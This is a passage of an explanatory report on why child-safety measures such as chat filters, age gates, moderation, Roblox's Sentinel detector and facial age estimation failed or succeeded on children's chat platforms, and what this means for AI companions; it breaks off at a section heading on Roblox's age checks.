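# Why child-safety measures failed on earlier chat platforms, and which failures are recurring in AI companions

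## What were the safeguards on children's chat meant to prevent?

Since the late 1990s, children have talked online with people they have never met, in chat rooms, games, virtual worlds and social networks. The companies that ran these services tried to protect them with filters on what a child could type, questions about age, moderators and report buttons, and some ended chat altogether. Companies, parents and legislators most feared grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse or exploit the child sexually. AI companions arrived in the 2020s, and the companies behind them have adopted many of the same protections.

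### Grooming as a sequence

Researchers usually describe grooming as a process with recognisable steps, though they cut it up differently. Rachel O'Connell's account of online grooming, which many later studies follow, has six stages. The five-stage model that Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor tested in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* describes abuse in person, and the British children's charity NSPCC works with four stages. Their common ground, in the order in which a chat service might notice it, is roughly this:

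1. **Finding a child.** Offenders set up false profiles, often posing as someone of the child's own age, according to INHOPE's *The stages of grooming*, a guide from the international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material. Online they can try very many children at little cost. One accepted friend request out of a thousand is enough.
2. **Winning trust.** The offender asks about family, school and hobbies, pays compliments, sometimes sends gifts, and is always there to talk.
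3. **Moving to a private channel.** The offender suggests continuing in private messages, often on another service with weaker detection or with encryption that hides messages from everyone except sender and recipient. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Online environments offer diverse opportunities for those seeking to groom* calls this "off-platforming".
4. **Sexual demands.** Sexual talk comes in gradually, then requests for images, and in some cases a proposal to meet.
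5. **Secrecy.** The offender persuades the child that the relationship is special and needs protecting from outsiders, or threatens to release images the child has already sent. *Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)*, a 2025 article on why victims tell or stay silent, describes both tactics.

*Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, a 2025 study of grooming chat logs, notes that O'Connell's stages do not always come in order in real cases, and that secrecy in particular starts well before the end. In her third stage, risk assessment, the offender finds out whether parents or other adults are watching the child's conversations. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026), on how parents and teenagers respond to grooming, places the request for secrecy at this point, before anything sexual has happened. An offender who follows this pattern has therefore asked about supervision at home before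 running much risk of triggering the platform's safeguards.

*Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* (Kaya and Erdem, 2026), a research review, cites an analysis of real conversations in which only some offenders built rapport slowly, while others turned sexual at once. A safeguard designed to detect a slow approach would do little against immediate sexual messages, and vice versa.

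UK police recorded 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a single year, a record, according to the NSPCC's *We're urging tech giants to act*. But strangers met online account for a small part of child sexual abuse. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* (Jeglic and Winters, 2023) surveyed 332 American adults who had suffered unwanted sexual contact as minors in 2001 or later. Only 8.5% had first met the abuser online, although about half had communicated with the abuser electronically. The respondents were volunteers on a paid survey site, and the study covered only physical abuse, so it leaves out children who were abused entirely online. Even so, it suggests that the danger most chat safeguards assumed, an adult stranger contacting a child, is only part of the problem.

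### Where each safeguard was supposed to intervene

**Age checks** aim at the first step. An age gate asks users for their age or birth date and accepts the answer. Age assurance means any method that goes beyond the user's word, such as checking an identity document, inferring age from behaviour, or facial age estimation, in which software estimates age from a picture of the face. Companies have used these checks mostly to keep young children off services built for older people. In principle, the checks can also keep adults out of spaces built for children, which is the use most directly relevant to grooming.

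**Filtered chat** targets the steps where an offender needs particular words. The strictest version is menu chat, in which users can send only ready-made phrases, so nobody can send a phone number unless a phrase on the menu contains one. An allow-list gives children more freedom by letting them type their own messages, but only with approved words. A block-list stops only banned words, so it lets through any word the company hasn't thought of, which an allow-list would stop. Companies used both kinds of list against sexual language and the personal details (surnames, addresses, phone numbers) that an offender needs to continue the conversation elsewhere. Trust-building is harder to filter because it consists largely of ordinary talk about school and pets, and an earlier study that *From Vulnerable to Resilient* cites found that this stage dominates offenders' conversations.

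**Moderation** is the review of users' messages or conduct by staff, volunteers or software, before or after others see them. It can work at any step of grooming, provided a person or program can see the conversation. On most large services today, software does the first pass. *Trust, Play, and Platforms* (Bradshaw and Jackson, 2026), a comparison of games and social media, describes keyword filters and machine-learning classifiers (programs trained on examples to recognise a type of message) that flag suspect material, after which people review the ambiguous or severe cases. The paper identifies live play and live voice as difficult to moderate because the harm is over before a reviewer arrives, and private messages because the abuse happens out of public view. The third step of grooming moves the child into that kind of private space.

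**Reporting and blocking** let a child send a complaint to the company's moderators or stop another user from contacting them. The child must first feel that something is wrong, usually around the time of the sexual demands, and then be willing to act against someone who may by then be a close friend, which can be hard. *Online Grooming* (2022), a survey of 1,200 American children aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found that nearly a quarter had stayed in contact with someone online who made them uncomfortable.

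Thorn also found that two-thirds of the children had been asked by an online contact to move from a public forum to a private conversation on another platform. The figure is probably more a measure of normal life online, where friends often move to private chats, than of danger, although it is often read as the latter. This makes grooming hard for moderators to spot, because its third step looks like what most teenagers do.

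**Parental controls** are settings or separate programs that let a parent restrict a child's contacts, switch chat off, or see whom the child talks to. They are meant to counter secrecy. According to Verdict, a business technology site, several children's services also took a softer approach, explaining the dangers to parents and advising them on how to check in with a child.

Closing chat, either for everyone or for users below a certain age, removes every step at once on that service. Whether this protects the child depends on where the child goes next.

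Nobody designed these measures as one system. The NSPCC's *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), which the charity commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC, argues that they ought to form one, with a tool for every stage and with platforms sharing signals about suspicious users who move between them. The proposal seems sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kaya and Erdem conclude that platforms without effective age checks, moderation or reporting may make grooming easier, but their review covers only 13 publications. The randomised trial they describe tested a short course on grooming, not a platform feature. Among the 856 adolescents in the study, those who took the course had fewer sexualised interactions with adults who solicited them over six months of follow-up.

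### The services

The places where children met strangers changed every few years, and each new type of service made some steps of grooming easier than others.

| Opened | Service | What children could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | MSN and Yahoo chat rooms | Type to anyone in an open room, with private messages a click away |
| 2000 | Habbo | Walk a cartoon figure through a virtual hotel and chat with other guests |
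| 2003 | Toontown | Play a Disney game with tightly restricted chat |
| 2003 | MySpace | Publish a profile that strangers could read and answer |
| 2005 | Club Penguin | Play and chat in a moderated world made for children |
| 2006 | Roblox | Play games that other users have built, and chat while playing |
| 2009 | Omegle | Talk to a random stranger, at first by text and soon by video |
| 2010 | Instagram | Share photos, and from 2013 send private messages |

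Toontown and Club Penguin were among many online worlds for children that opened in the 2000s. Most had closed by the end of the 2010s as children moved to social media. These worlds marketed their safety features to parents, while general-audience services simply declared that young children did not use them.

### COPPA and the age of 13

That declaration stems from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the US Congress passed in 1998 and which took effect in April 2000. A company that runs a commercial website or online service for children under 13 must, with a few exceptions, obtain a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from them. A general-audience service has the same duty once it actually knows that a user is under 13.

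This kind of parental consent is expensive to collect, and many parents will not bother to give it, because they may have to return a signed form, use a payment card or call a staffed telephone line before the child can start. A general-audience service could avoid the requirement by setting its minimum age at 13 and turning away anyone who entered a younger age. Most of the large services did this, and because the largest were American, the age limit spread to other countries. It also gave younger children a reason to enter a false birth date.

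COPPA is a privacy law, and it does not address most of the grooming sequence. It does not require companies to find out who is talking to a child, and it stops protecting children when they turn 13, although [Kaya and Erdem's review](#) puts most victims between 12 and 17. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, wrote a rule under which a company that let a child post personal details in a public chat room was collecting those details, unless it removed them first. This gave children's worlds a reason to filter names and phone numbers besides the fear of predators.

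### AI companions and how many young people use them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for ongoing personal, emotional or role-play conversation, or widely used that way. Character.AI, where users talk with invented or imitated characters, was designed for this. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but it counts as a companion for users who treat it as a confidant. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of American adults, reports that people use companions for amusement, to share the events of their lives, to get relationship advice and to have company when they feel lonely.

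The broadest recent figures on young people come from a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which came first. Some 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so the typical companion user has friends. A separate survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries had an AI companion, and that most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of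 young people have an AI companion* (2026).

Both samples include adults. For younger children, the best source is a census by Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families. It was published in October 2026 and is based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) puts the share at 36% at age 9, 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. About a quarter of the 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly.

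The published figures cover all chatbots, not only companions, and include even a child who asks ChatGPT one question about dinosaurs. They are therefore an upper limit on companion use at these ages, and actual use is probably much lower. The figures are stronger evidence about age limits, because the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

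## Why did filtered chat let harmful contact through?

A chat filter checks the words someone types but has no information about who is typing or why, and in grooming those usually matter more. Even so, nearly every online game for children had some kind of filter, according to *MMO Family*, Engadget's column on games and family life.

### How each kind of filter works

A block-list filter splits a message into words or strings of letters, checks each one against a list of banned terms, and then masks the match or refuses the whole message. The list is hard to keep current because slang changes quickly. An Engadget columnist reckoned that a filter covering every profanity in Urban Dictionary, the online slang dictionary, would be out of date within a week.

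Block-lists also stop harmless messages. Software that searches for strings of letters will find a banned word inside an innocent longer one. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose name contains an obscenity. In Wizard101, a game about young wizards, another player asked the columnist about an unusual wand. The columnist tried to explain that it came from a promotional code in a magazine, but the filter removed nearly all of the answer and of several rewordings, and the other player stomped off.

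An allow-list blocks new slang and odd spellings by default, but it also blocks unusual names, foreign words and much of what a child might reasonably want to say. Because it checks only individual words, players can still combine approved words into messages the company would not allow.

A company can also block digits to keep children from sharing phone numbers. Free Realms, an online fantasy game for children, did not let them type numbers. Engadget reports that they still held auctions all day by spelling prices in ways the filter allowed. They could presumably have exchanged phone numbers the same way.

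Menu chat replaces typing with preset phrases, so spelling tricks don't work. But children can say only what the designers thought of, which is mostly about the game. A child can't tell a friend about a bad day, or warn one about another player, unless the menu has a phrase for it.

### Disney and the secret codes

Disney tried several of these designs, as Randy Farmer, who had worked on some of the earliest virtual worlds, recalls in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown’s SpeedChat* (2007). In 1996 the company was considering HercWorld, an online world to go with its film *Hercules*, and consulted Farmer's firm, Electric Communities. Farmer asked what standard a message would have to meet. Disney answered that no child should be harassed, even one who didn't realise it was happening.

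Farmer and his colleagues replied that the standard ruled out chat, because meeting it would mean "exorbitantly high moderation costs". They already considered text filters useless for the purpose, so people would have had to do the moderating.

Someone at the meeting suggested a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager said it wouldn't work. The manager had come from Knowledge Adventure, a children's software company that had tried the idea in a world meant to link sick children in hospitals. The team had spent several weeks on menus that contained only basic grammar and harmless nouns such as cars and animals. Their first 14-year-old tester took a few minutes to write an unmistakably sexual sentence about a long-necked giraffe and a fluffy white bunny.

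Removing chat altogether did not solve the problem either. The plans for HercWorld, which never opened, let children push blocks and columns around to solve puzzles and make buildings. Farmer pointed out that players would use the blocks to spell swear words or their phone numbers.

Disney kept its standard, was still reluctant to pay for heavy moderation, and switched to prewritten sentences. A small online world for Zoog Disney, the company's television programming for pre-teens, offered dozens of them and ran for about six months. Disney developed the idea further in Toontown, where it was called SpeedChat. Players chose a subject and then a sentence from a submenu, and the game filled in details such as the items they needed for a quest.

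Toontown's designers also wanted real friends to be able to talk freely. With a parent's permission, the game generated a secret code that a child could print and hand to a friend in the playground to unlock typed chat between them. The chat menu had no way to spell out a code, so the designers presumed that only people who knew each other in real life would exchange codes (Bruce Schneier, *Ubiquity of Communication*, Schneier on Security, 2007).

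Soon after Toontown opened, Disney gave players houses with movable furniture. Players invited strangers in and arranged the furniture to show the code one character at a time, using menu phrases to confirm each step. Others used counted movements or posted codes on message boards. A wiki page on one of Disney's own sites described some of the methods, according to Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined (1996)*. Farmer had foreseen this problem with HercWorld's blocks.

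Farmer doesn't mention any child harmed through a traded code, and most of the traders were probably children who wanted to talk. But the story does show that trading a code took two willing players. Menu chat was good at stopping one person from forcing a message on another, but much weaker when both wanted to get round it. By the time an offender suggests moving to a private channel, the child often wants to go.

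### Why grooming often contains no banned word

Offenders build trust through small talk, which contains little for a filter to catch. ROOST, a nonprofit that shares safety software between companies, gives the example "What school do you go to". A filter that removes personal information lets this question through because it contains none. A parent would worry if the person asking were 40, or had asked twenty other children the same question that week, but neither fact would appear in the message.

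Filters also missed patterns that developed over time. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, has said that the company's older filters read only one or a few lines of text, while grooming develops over a very long period, TechSpot reports. Reading more of the conversation helps, but it takes far more computing power, and the filter has to finish checking each message before the other child sees it.

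### What got past the filter on Roblox

The most detailed outside evidence on a modern filter comes from *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), with two colleagues, recorded the public chat window in four popular Roblox games during 2024 and 2025, on servers for ages 9+ and 13+. Software turned the video into text and recovered about 92% of the messages when checked against two hours of hand-typed transcript. The dataset contains 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, with the text as it appeared after Roblox's filter had masked what it caught.

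The researchers split the chat into blocks of 50 messages, because a message that looks harmless alone may look harmful in context. They labelled 2,000 blocks by hand and used them to choose a language model, which then sorted the rest. The model put 5,208 blocks in its most serious category. The researchers read samples from each type of harm until no new patterns appeared. Of the 440 cases they checked, they confirmed 322 as unsafe and rejected 118.

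Some of the harmful contact was obvious. In one exchange, a player gave an age of nine and, a few messages later, received a thinly disguised sexual invitation. In another, two players went from wanting to see each other, to describing the cars outside a house, to asking for an address. The filter masked one of the messages, but they kept talking about meeting that day.

The model labelled 1,255 blocks as grooming, and the researchers confirmed 54 of the 80 they read. The total probably doesn't measure how many adults were pursuing children, because the model was instructed to treat questions about age and invitations to follow someone on YouTube or Instagram as signs of danger, and children constantly ask each other these things. The researchers could see the messages but not who sent them. They call grooming the dominant type of harm, but the model found more blocks with profanity and more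 with bullying, and the team read twice as many grooming blocks as profanity blocks. The model also missed more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks in the hand-labelled set, so the researchers treat their results as a minimum. It is safest to conclude that a good deal of talk that breaks Roblox's rules got through, including some that would alarm parents.

The team also followed 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked, reading 12,612 messages in all. These users reworded, respelled or broke up blocked text, and some tried one variant after another until something passed. Roblox's filter helped them by replacing forbidden text with hash marks, which immediately showed senders that an attempt had failed.

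### Roblox's filters now

The recordings predate two changes. Since January 2026 players have had to pass a facial age check before they can chat, and in March the company announced a stronger text filter in Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). The filter now has three layers:

- a set of rules that staff can update within minutes when something happens in the news;
- small, fast models, each trained for a narrow task such as finding forbidden words;
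- very large models, which are slower but better at context, and which receive only the messages that the small models cannot settle.

Roblox says this cut the number of missed attempts to share or ask for personal information by a factor of 20, but the announcement gives neither the old rate nor the new one. The company also began rewriting profanity instead of masking it, so that other players can still understand the sentence. Everyone in the chat is notified when the software changes the text.

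A separate detector for personal information has become better at using the surrounding messages to interpret each one. Its score, which combines how much it finds with how often it is right, rose from 63 to 91 out of 100, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Roblox blocks all the personal information it detects by default. Roblox (2025) described exceptions for adults and teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other as "Trusted Connections". This resembles Toontown's strict chat for strangers and looser chat for friends, and it also depends on the friends being real ones.

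Filter performance also varies by language. Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English but still has no effective tools for Arabic, according to *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026). Roblox chat is switched off entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

Some contact involves no message for a filter to read. Ars Technica's *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids* (2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator tested Roblox in 2026 and found that adult strangers could still send children connection requests and view their profiles, including their interests.

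### Sentinel

Roblox's answer to the problem of time is Sentinel, a system that has run since late 2024 and looks for patterns across many messages. It works in four steps, according to Roblox (2025):

1. The software collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. It compares the embedding with two collections. One holds ordinary chat from players with long, clean records. The other holds about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had confirmed child endangerment. "Hey, how are you?" lies closer to the first, and "Where are you from?" closer to the second. Messages that resemble neither drop out.
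3. It tracks each player's scores over time. An average would bury a few worrying messages under hundreds of harmless ones, so Sentinel measures skewness, which shows whether a small number of extreme scores is pulling the distribution to one side. It also corrects for volume, so that a player doesn't look dangerous merely for talking a lot.
4. When the pattern is strong, or is moving in that direction, the case goes to trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI staff. Their decisions supply new examples for the collections.

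One question about where a child lives is therefore not enough to bring in an analyst, but several such questions may be. This design is better suited to the trust-building stage than any word list. It is less useful against an offender who turns sexual in the first few messages, whom the ordinary filter has to catch.

Roblox says that Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. The company credited Sentinel with 35% of the cases it detected in that period, and PocketGamer.biz reports a share of nearly 70% for the year to 7 August 2026. Both figures are shares of the cases Roblox detected, so they leave out any it missed. The rise could mean that Sentinel is finding more cases or that the other methods are finding fewer.

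All of these figures come from Roblox. The company has published the code, and ROOST now distributes a version with tools that let other platforms test it on their own labelled conversations. This makes an outside check possible, but ROOST's announcement includes no results from one.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of every million messages on a hypothetical service are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every million messages, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 9,999 (1% of the other 999,900), so just under 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

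| Illustrative case | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful in 1,000,000, with 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same messages, with 0.01% wrongly flagged | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 harmful in 10,000, with 1% wrongly flagged | 95 | 99 | 49% |

In the second row, the detector raises a hundredth as many false alarms and still catches as many real cases. That is hard to achieve, because a stricter alarm threshold usually means missing more real cases. The third row keeps the original detector but applies it to a group of messages in which harm is a hundred times more common. Sentinel does something like this when it passes on only players with a worrying pattern. Kaushik and Hasan also recommend this approach. Because a small number of users account for most of the masked messages, they suggest saving the slower,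 more capable models for people the filter has already caught several times.

Real detectors often do worse than the one in the example. Roblox's voice detector catches 61% of violations when its false-alarm rate is set at 1%, according to Roblox (2026). Because it looks for common violations such as swearing and harassment as well as worse ones, a much larger share of its flags will be right than in the example. In the Roblox chat study, only about a third of the language model's flags were right on the hand-labelled set, where roughly one block in seven was unsafe.

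The volume of messages makes this worse. Roblox players send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, so a 1% error rate would mean about 61 million mistakes daily. An ordinary filter's mistake only masks a player's word, but if an analyst had to read a conversation for every flag, no company could staff the work.

False alarms also reach the authorities. Roblox sent NCMEC more than 65,000 reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. S&P Global notes that Kaufman has said the company's algorithms flag three-quarters of what it reports before any user complains. In a letter to the committee's chairman, NCMEC complained that companies across the industry advertise how many reports they send while millions of those reports lack basic information. Roblox disputes that its own reports have significant problems, but it told the chairman in May that it had changed its reporting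 threshold to reduce the "noise" of reports on which nobody could act (Roblox, 2026). Some earlier reports had named children as victims when they were probably only bystanders in the same chat.

The threshold can also leave harmful contact unreported. In an earlier letter, Roblox (2026) explained that it would probably have nothing to report to NCMEC when sadistic exploitation shows up on its service only as a suggestion to move elsewhere, even though the suggestion breaks its rules. Roblox can therefore detect the move to a private channel, which is often the last step it will see, and still have no grounds for alerting anyone outside the company.

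### What filters did stop

In the Roblox recordings, the filter masked at least part of 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total. Some of those masks were surely mistakes, but many others stopped children from seeing insults, sexual remarks and phone numbers they hadn't asked for. Most of the harm children meet in game chat is of this crude kind, which filters handle best.

Filters are also more useful when the service leaves few other channels open. Roblox told the British regulator Ofcom that it does not encrypt chat, so its software can read every message, and that players cannot send each other images or videos in chat. An offender who wants a photograph has to persuade the child to move to another service. Wizard101 restricted the messages children received as well as those they sent. According to a reader's comment under Farmer's essay, older players could choose to type freely, but a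 child on restricted chat saw only messages made up of approved words.

Sentinel's 1,200 reports included attempts to get past Roblox's filters, so a filter that failed to stop a message could still help identify its sender. Telling players when they have broken a rule also seems to help a little. In Roblox's experiments, warnings and short chat suspensions cut the number of filtered messages by 5%.

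The Engadget columnist argued that games should loosen their filters and accept that some bad messages will get through, because children need to talk to play together and must learn to deal with unpleasant strangers eventually. The columnist noted that dozens of children's games let players move objects about, and that visitors to another player's house mostly found impressive designs, not obscenities. This argument is fair for swearing but weaker for grooming, because a single conversation that gets through can do lasting damage and children cannot be expected to notice danger the filter missed.

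## Why did asking for a birth date not work, and do face checks work better?

A filter applies the same rules to a message no matter who typed it. To treat a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old differently, a company first has to know the user's age, and for about 20 years most companies just asked. At the usual age gate, users entered their birth date in a form, and a program compared it with a minimum age.

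A program that asks for a birth date has nothing to check it against, so a child can enter an earlier year to use a service for older people, and an adult can enter a later one to pass as a child. Researchers know far more about the children who lie than about the adults, because parents will answer survey questions about their children and offenders mostly won't answer questions about themselves.

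A false birth date also stays on a child's account after sign-up. Suppose a 10-year-old claims to be 13 to join a social network. Five years later the company's records show an 18-year-old, although the child is 15. Every protection that depends on age, such as a rule against messages from unknown adults, then switches off in the middle of the years when grooming is most common. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, 22% of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over. Ofcom has since cancelled the next round, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, because it no longer considers the method feasible.

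### COPPA and the value of not knowing

COPPA made the age gate attractive to general-audience services because their duties depended on what they actually knew about a user's age. The Federal Trade Commission lets such a service rely on the answer to an age question if the question is neutral, meaning it doesn't hint at which answer will let the user in. The Commission also advises companies to stop children from immediately going back and entering another date. A company that asks properly has met its duty even if a nine-year-old answers "13".

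Looking any further can only add to the company's duties. If its staff read profiles for signs of age, they may discover thousands of users under 13, and the company must then delete their data or contact their parents. In 2014, Yelp, the restaurant review service, paid $450,000 to settle the Commission's charges after its app registered several thousand people who had entered birth dates showing they were under 13. The charge depended on Yelp having those dates in its records, so the Commission would have had a much harder case if the app had never asked for them.

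Services aimed at children could not use this defence, so the cheap option was open only to the general-audience services that children were moving to.

### Parents who helped with the lie

The best evidence on how Facebook's minimum age of 13 worked in practice comes from *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), which surveyed a national sample of 1,007 American parents and guardians living with a child aged 10 to 14. According to a summary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2011), 55% of the 12-year-olds had a Facebook account, as did 32% of the 11-year-olds and 19% of the 10-year-olds.

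Most of these children had joined with their parents' knowledge. Of all parents surveyed, 36% knew that their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, and 68% of those had helped create the account. Among parents of 12-year-olds with accounts, 82% knew about it when the child signed up and 76% helped. These figures are probably too low, since some parents would not have known about an account and others would not have wanted to admit to helping.

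According to boyd and colleagues, COPPA led companies to shut children out and so undermined the parents' choices it was supposed to protect. A parent who wanted a 12-year-old to share photos with a grandmother had no honest way to allow it. The survey is good evidence that parents did not treat the age limit as a safety rule. It is weaker evidence that the law was to blame, because it can't show what parents would have done without COPPA, and Facebook could have built a consent process for younger children but chose not to.

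Recent British figures suggest that parents have become somewhat stricter, although the survey questions differ too much for a direct comparison. In 2026, 62% of parents of children under 18 said they would not allow social media before the minimum age and 25% said they would, according to Ofcom research reported by the local news site South West Londoner. Many parents don't know what the limit is. In Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), 83% knew that social media had minimum ages, but only 32% named 13 as the usual minimum.

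The same research found that 90% of British 8- to 12-year-olds use at least one online service with a minimum age of 13 or more. YouTube is the most used, at 63%, followed by WhatsApp at 52% and TikTok at 45%. Not all of these children have lied about their age, since a child can watch YouTube without an account or on a parent's. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that a minimum age of 13 keeps many younger children out.

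### MySpace and the attorneys general

Parents helped children seem older, but American politicians in the mid-2000s mainly feared adults who pretended to be younger. MySpace, then the largest social network in the United States, became the test case. It required users to be at least 14 and gave 14- and 15-year-olds extra protection from strangers. In 2006, for example, it stopped adults from sending them friend requests unless the adult already knew the child's email address or surname. But the rule did not stop adults who had registered as 15-year-olds.

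State attorneys general, led by Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Roy Cooper of North Carolina, pressed MySpace to verify ages and get parents' permission. They also demanded to know how many convicted sex offenders had profiles. The company compared its members with a database of registered offenders and by July 2007 had found and removed about 29,000. This method missed offenders who had hidden their identity, because it could only find people whose profile details matched the database.

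In January 2008 MySpace reached an agreement with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia. It promised to make the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default and to let parents submit a child's email address so that nobody could open an account with it. It also agreed to set up an expert group, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, to find out whether anyone could verify users' ages. The attorney general of Texas refused to sign because the agreement did not require age verification.

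Harvard's Berkman Center ran the task force. John Palfrey chaired it and danah boyd was one of its directors, three years before they published the Facebook survey together. Technology companies submitted about 40 products for its advisers to assess. The final report, which came out in January 2009, recommended against making any one technology compulsory, and it found several problems with age verification in particular:

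- Companies check an adult's age remotely by comparing a name and address with public records, and few such records exist for children.
- A remote check can confirm that a person exists and is 43, but not that this person is the one at the keyboard.
- Schools or notaries could confirm children's ages in person, but only with political support and a great deal of public acceptance.
- Any central store of children's identities would itself be a danger to their privacy and security.

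The task force also concluded that children were more likely to be bullied or harassed by other young people than approached by adult strangers, and that teenagers abused by adults often knew they were dealing with an adult. Blumenthal rejected this, arguing that academic statistics understated what his office saw in real cases. He had some reason to be suspicious, because MySpace had set up the task force and its members included large internet companies that would have had to pay for verification.

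Its technical objections have nevertheless held up well. They explain why the age gate survived for another decade and a half, and they are a fair test of any replacement. A better method would have to work for people without identity records, establish who is actually present, and avoid creating a database of identities.

### How software estimates age from a face

Facial age estimation avoids the problem of missing records, since everyone has a face. Developers train a program on many photographs of people whose ages they know. The program learns which patterns of pixels go with which ages, then estimates the age of the person in a new photograph. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining facial age estimation* that the program does not try to identify the person. Face recognition compares an old picture with a new one to decide whether they show the same person, whereas age estimation needs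 only one picture, which the operator can delete afterwards.

The most thorough public test comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that invites developers to submit their software. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran the software on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, and reported the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which NIST keeps updating. Their main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age, counting overestimates and underestimates alike.

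On the same set of visa photographs, the best software's error in estimating age fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years a decade later. But in the August 2025 edition, the error for people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices ranged from 2.2 years for the best entry to 5.9 for the worst. Many entries did worse on the border photographs, which were taken with cheap webcams and so are a better guide to what a child's tablet might produce.

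Small children's ages are easier to estimate because their faces change quickly. The entry from Regula, one of the stronger developers, misjudged 9-year-olds by an average of 1.0 year, 13-year-olds by 1.7 and 16-year-olds by 2.2. Some weaker entries were wrong by more than seven years for 13-year-olds. Errors grow through the early teens, the ages at which most services set their limits. The photographs all came from Mexican visa applications, so errors may be larger or smaller for other populations.

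Age estimates also vary between photos of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues tested age-estimation software on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in much the same pose. From one picture to the next, the estimated age changed by one to three years on average, depending on the software. Glasses and facial expression also affected the estimate. A person who fails the check may therefore pass by trying again, unless the service limits attempts.

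### Choosing a pass mark

The number of children who get through depends partly on the pass mark a company chooses, so the average error alone does not show it. The pass mark is the estimated age at which the software lets someone in without further proof.

Suppose that a program's errors follow a bell curve, are too high as often as too low, and have a standard deviation of two years, so that about two-thirds of its estimates fall within two years of the true age. A service for adults sets the pass mark at 18. A 16-year-old passes if the estimate is at least two years too high, which happens about 16% of the time. If the company raises the mark to 21, the estimate has to be at least five years too high, and fewer than 1% of 16-year-olds pass. But 20-year-olds now pass only if their estimates are at least a year too high, so the program turns away about 69% of them.

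| True age | Share who pass at a mark of 18 | Share who pass at a mark of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 17 | 31% | 2% |
| 18 | 50% | 7% |
| 20 | 84% | 31% |
| 22 | 98% | 69% |
| 25 | nearly all | 98% |

A company can choose which column to improve, but only a more accurate program improves both at once. Nearly all the adults the program turns away are in their late teens and early twenties, and they need another way to prove their age.

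Real software makes large mistakes more often than a bell curve predicts. In the example, a 17-year-old would pass for 25 about three times in 100,000. In the August 2025 results, the best program judged about 2% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, and the worst judged 52% to be. Part of the reason is that some programs consistently overestimate the ages of particular groups. One entry from Innovatrics judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or over, but no 17-year-old boys born in eastern Europe. If a company reports only one average figure, readers can't see differences this large or tell which children its check protects least.

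In the same data, a higher mark also rejected more adults. At a mark of 25, one of the most accurate programs rejected 14% of adults aged 18 to 71, counting each year of age equally, and at 31 it rejected a quarter of them.

Newer entries have narrowed some of these gaps. By May 2026, the lowest share of under-18s passing a pass mark of 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. There is still no single best program, because the rankings change with the age group, image resolution and pass mark, as Singal (2026) reports from the September results in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

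All these figures describe people who are not trying to fool the camera, so they don't measure how well face checks work on a 12-year-old alone in a bedroom who is trying to. NIST does not test disguises, make-up or other tricks, and its photographs come from offices and border posts, often with an official nearby.

### Roblox's age checks

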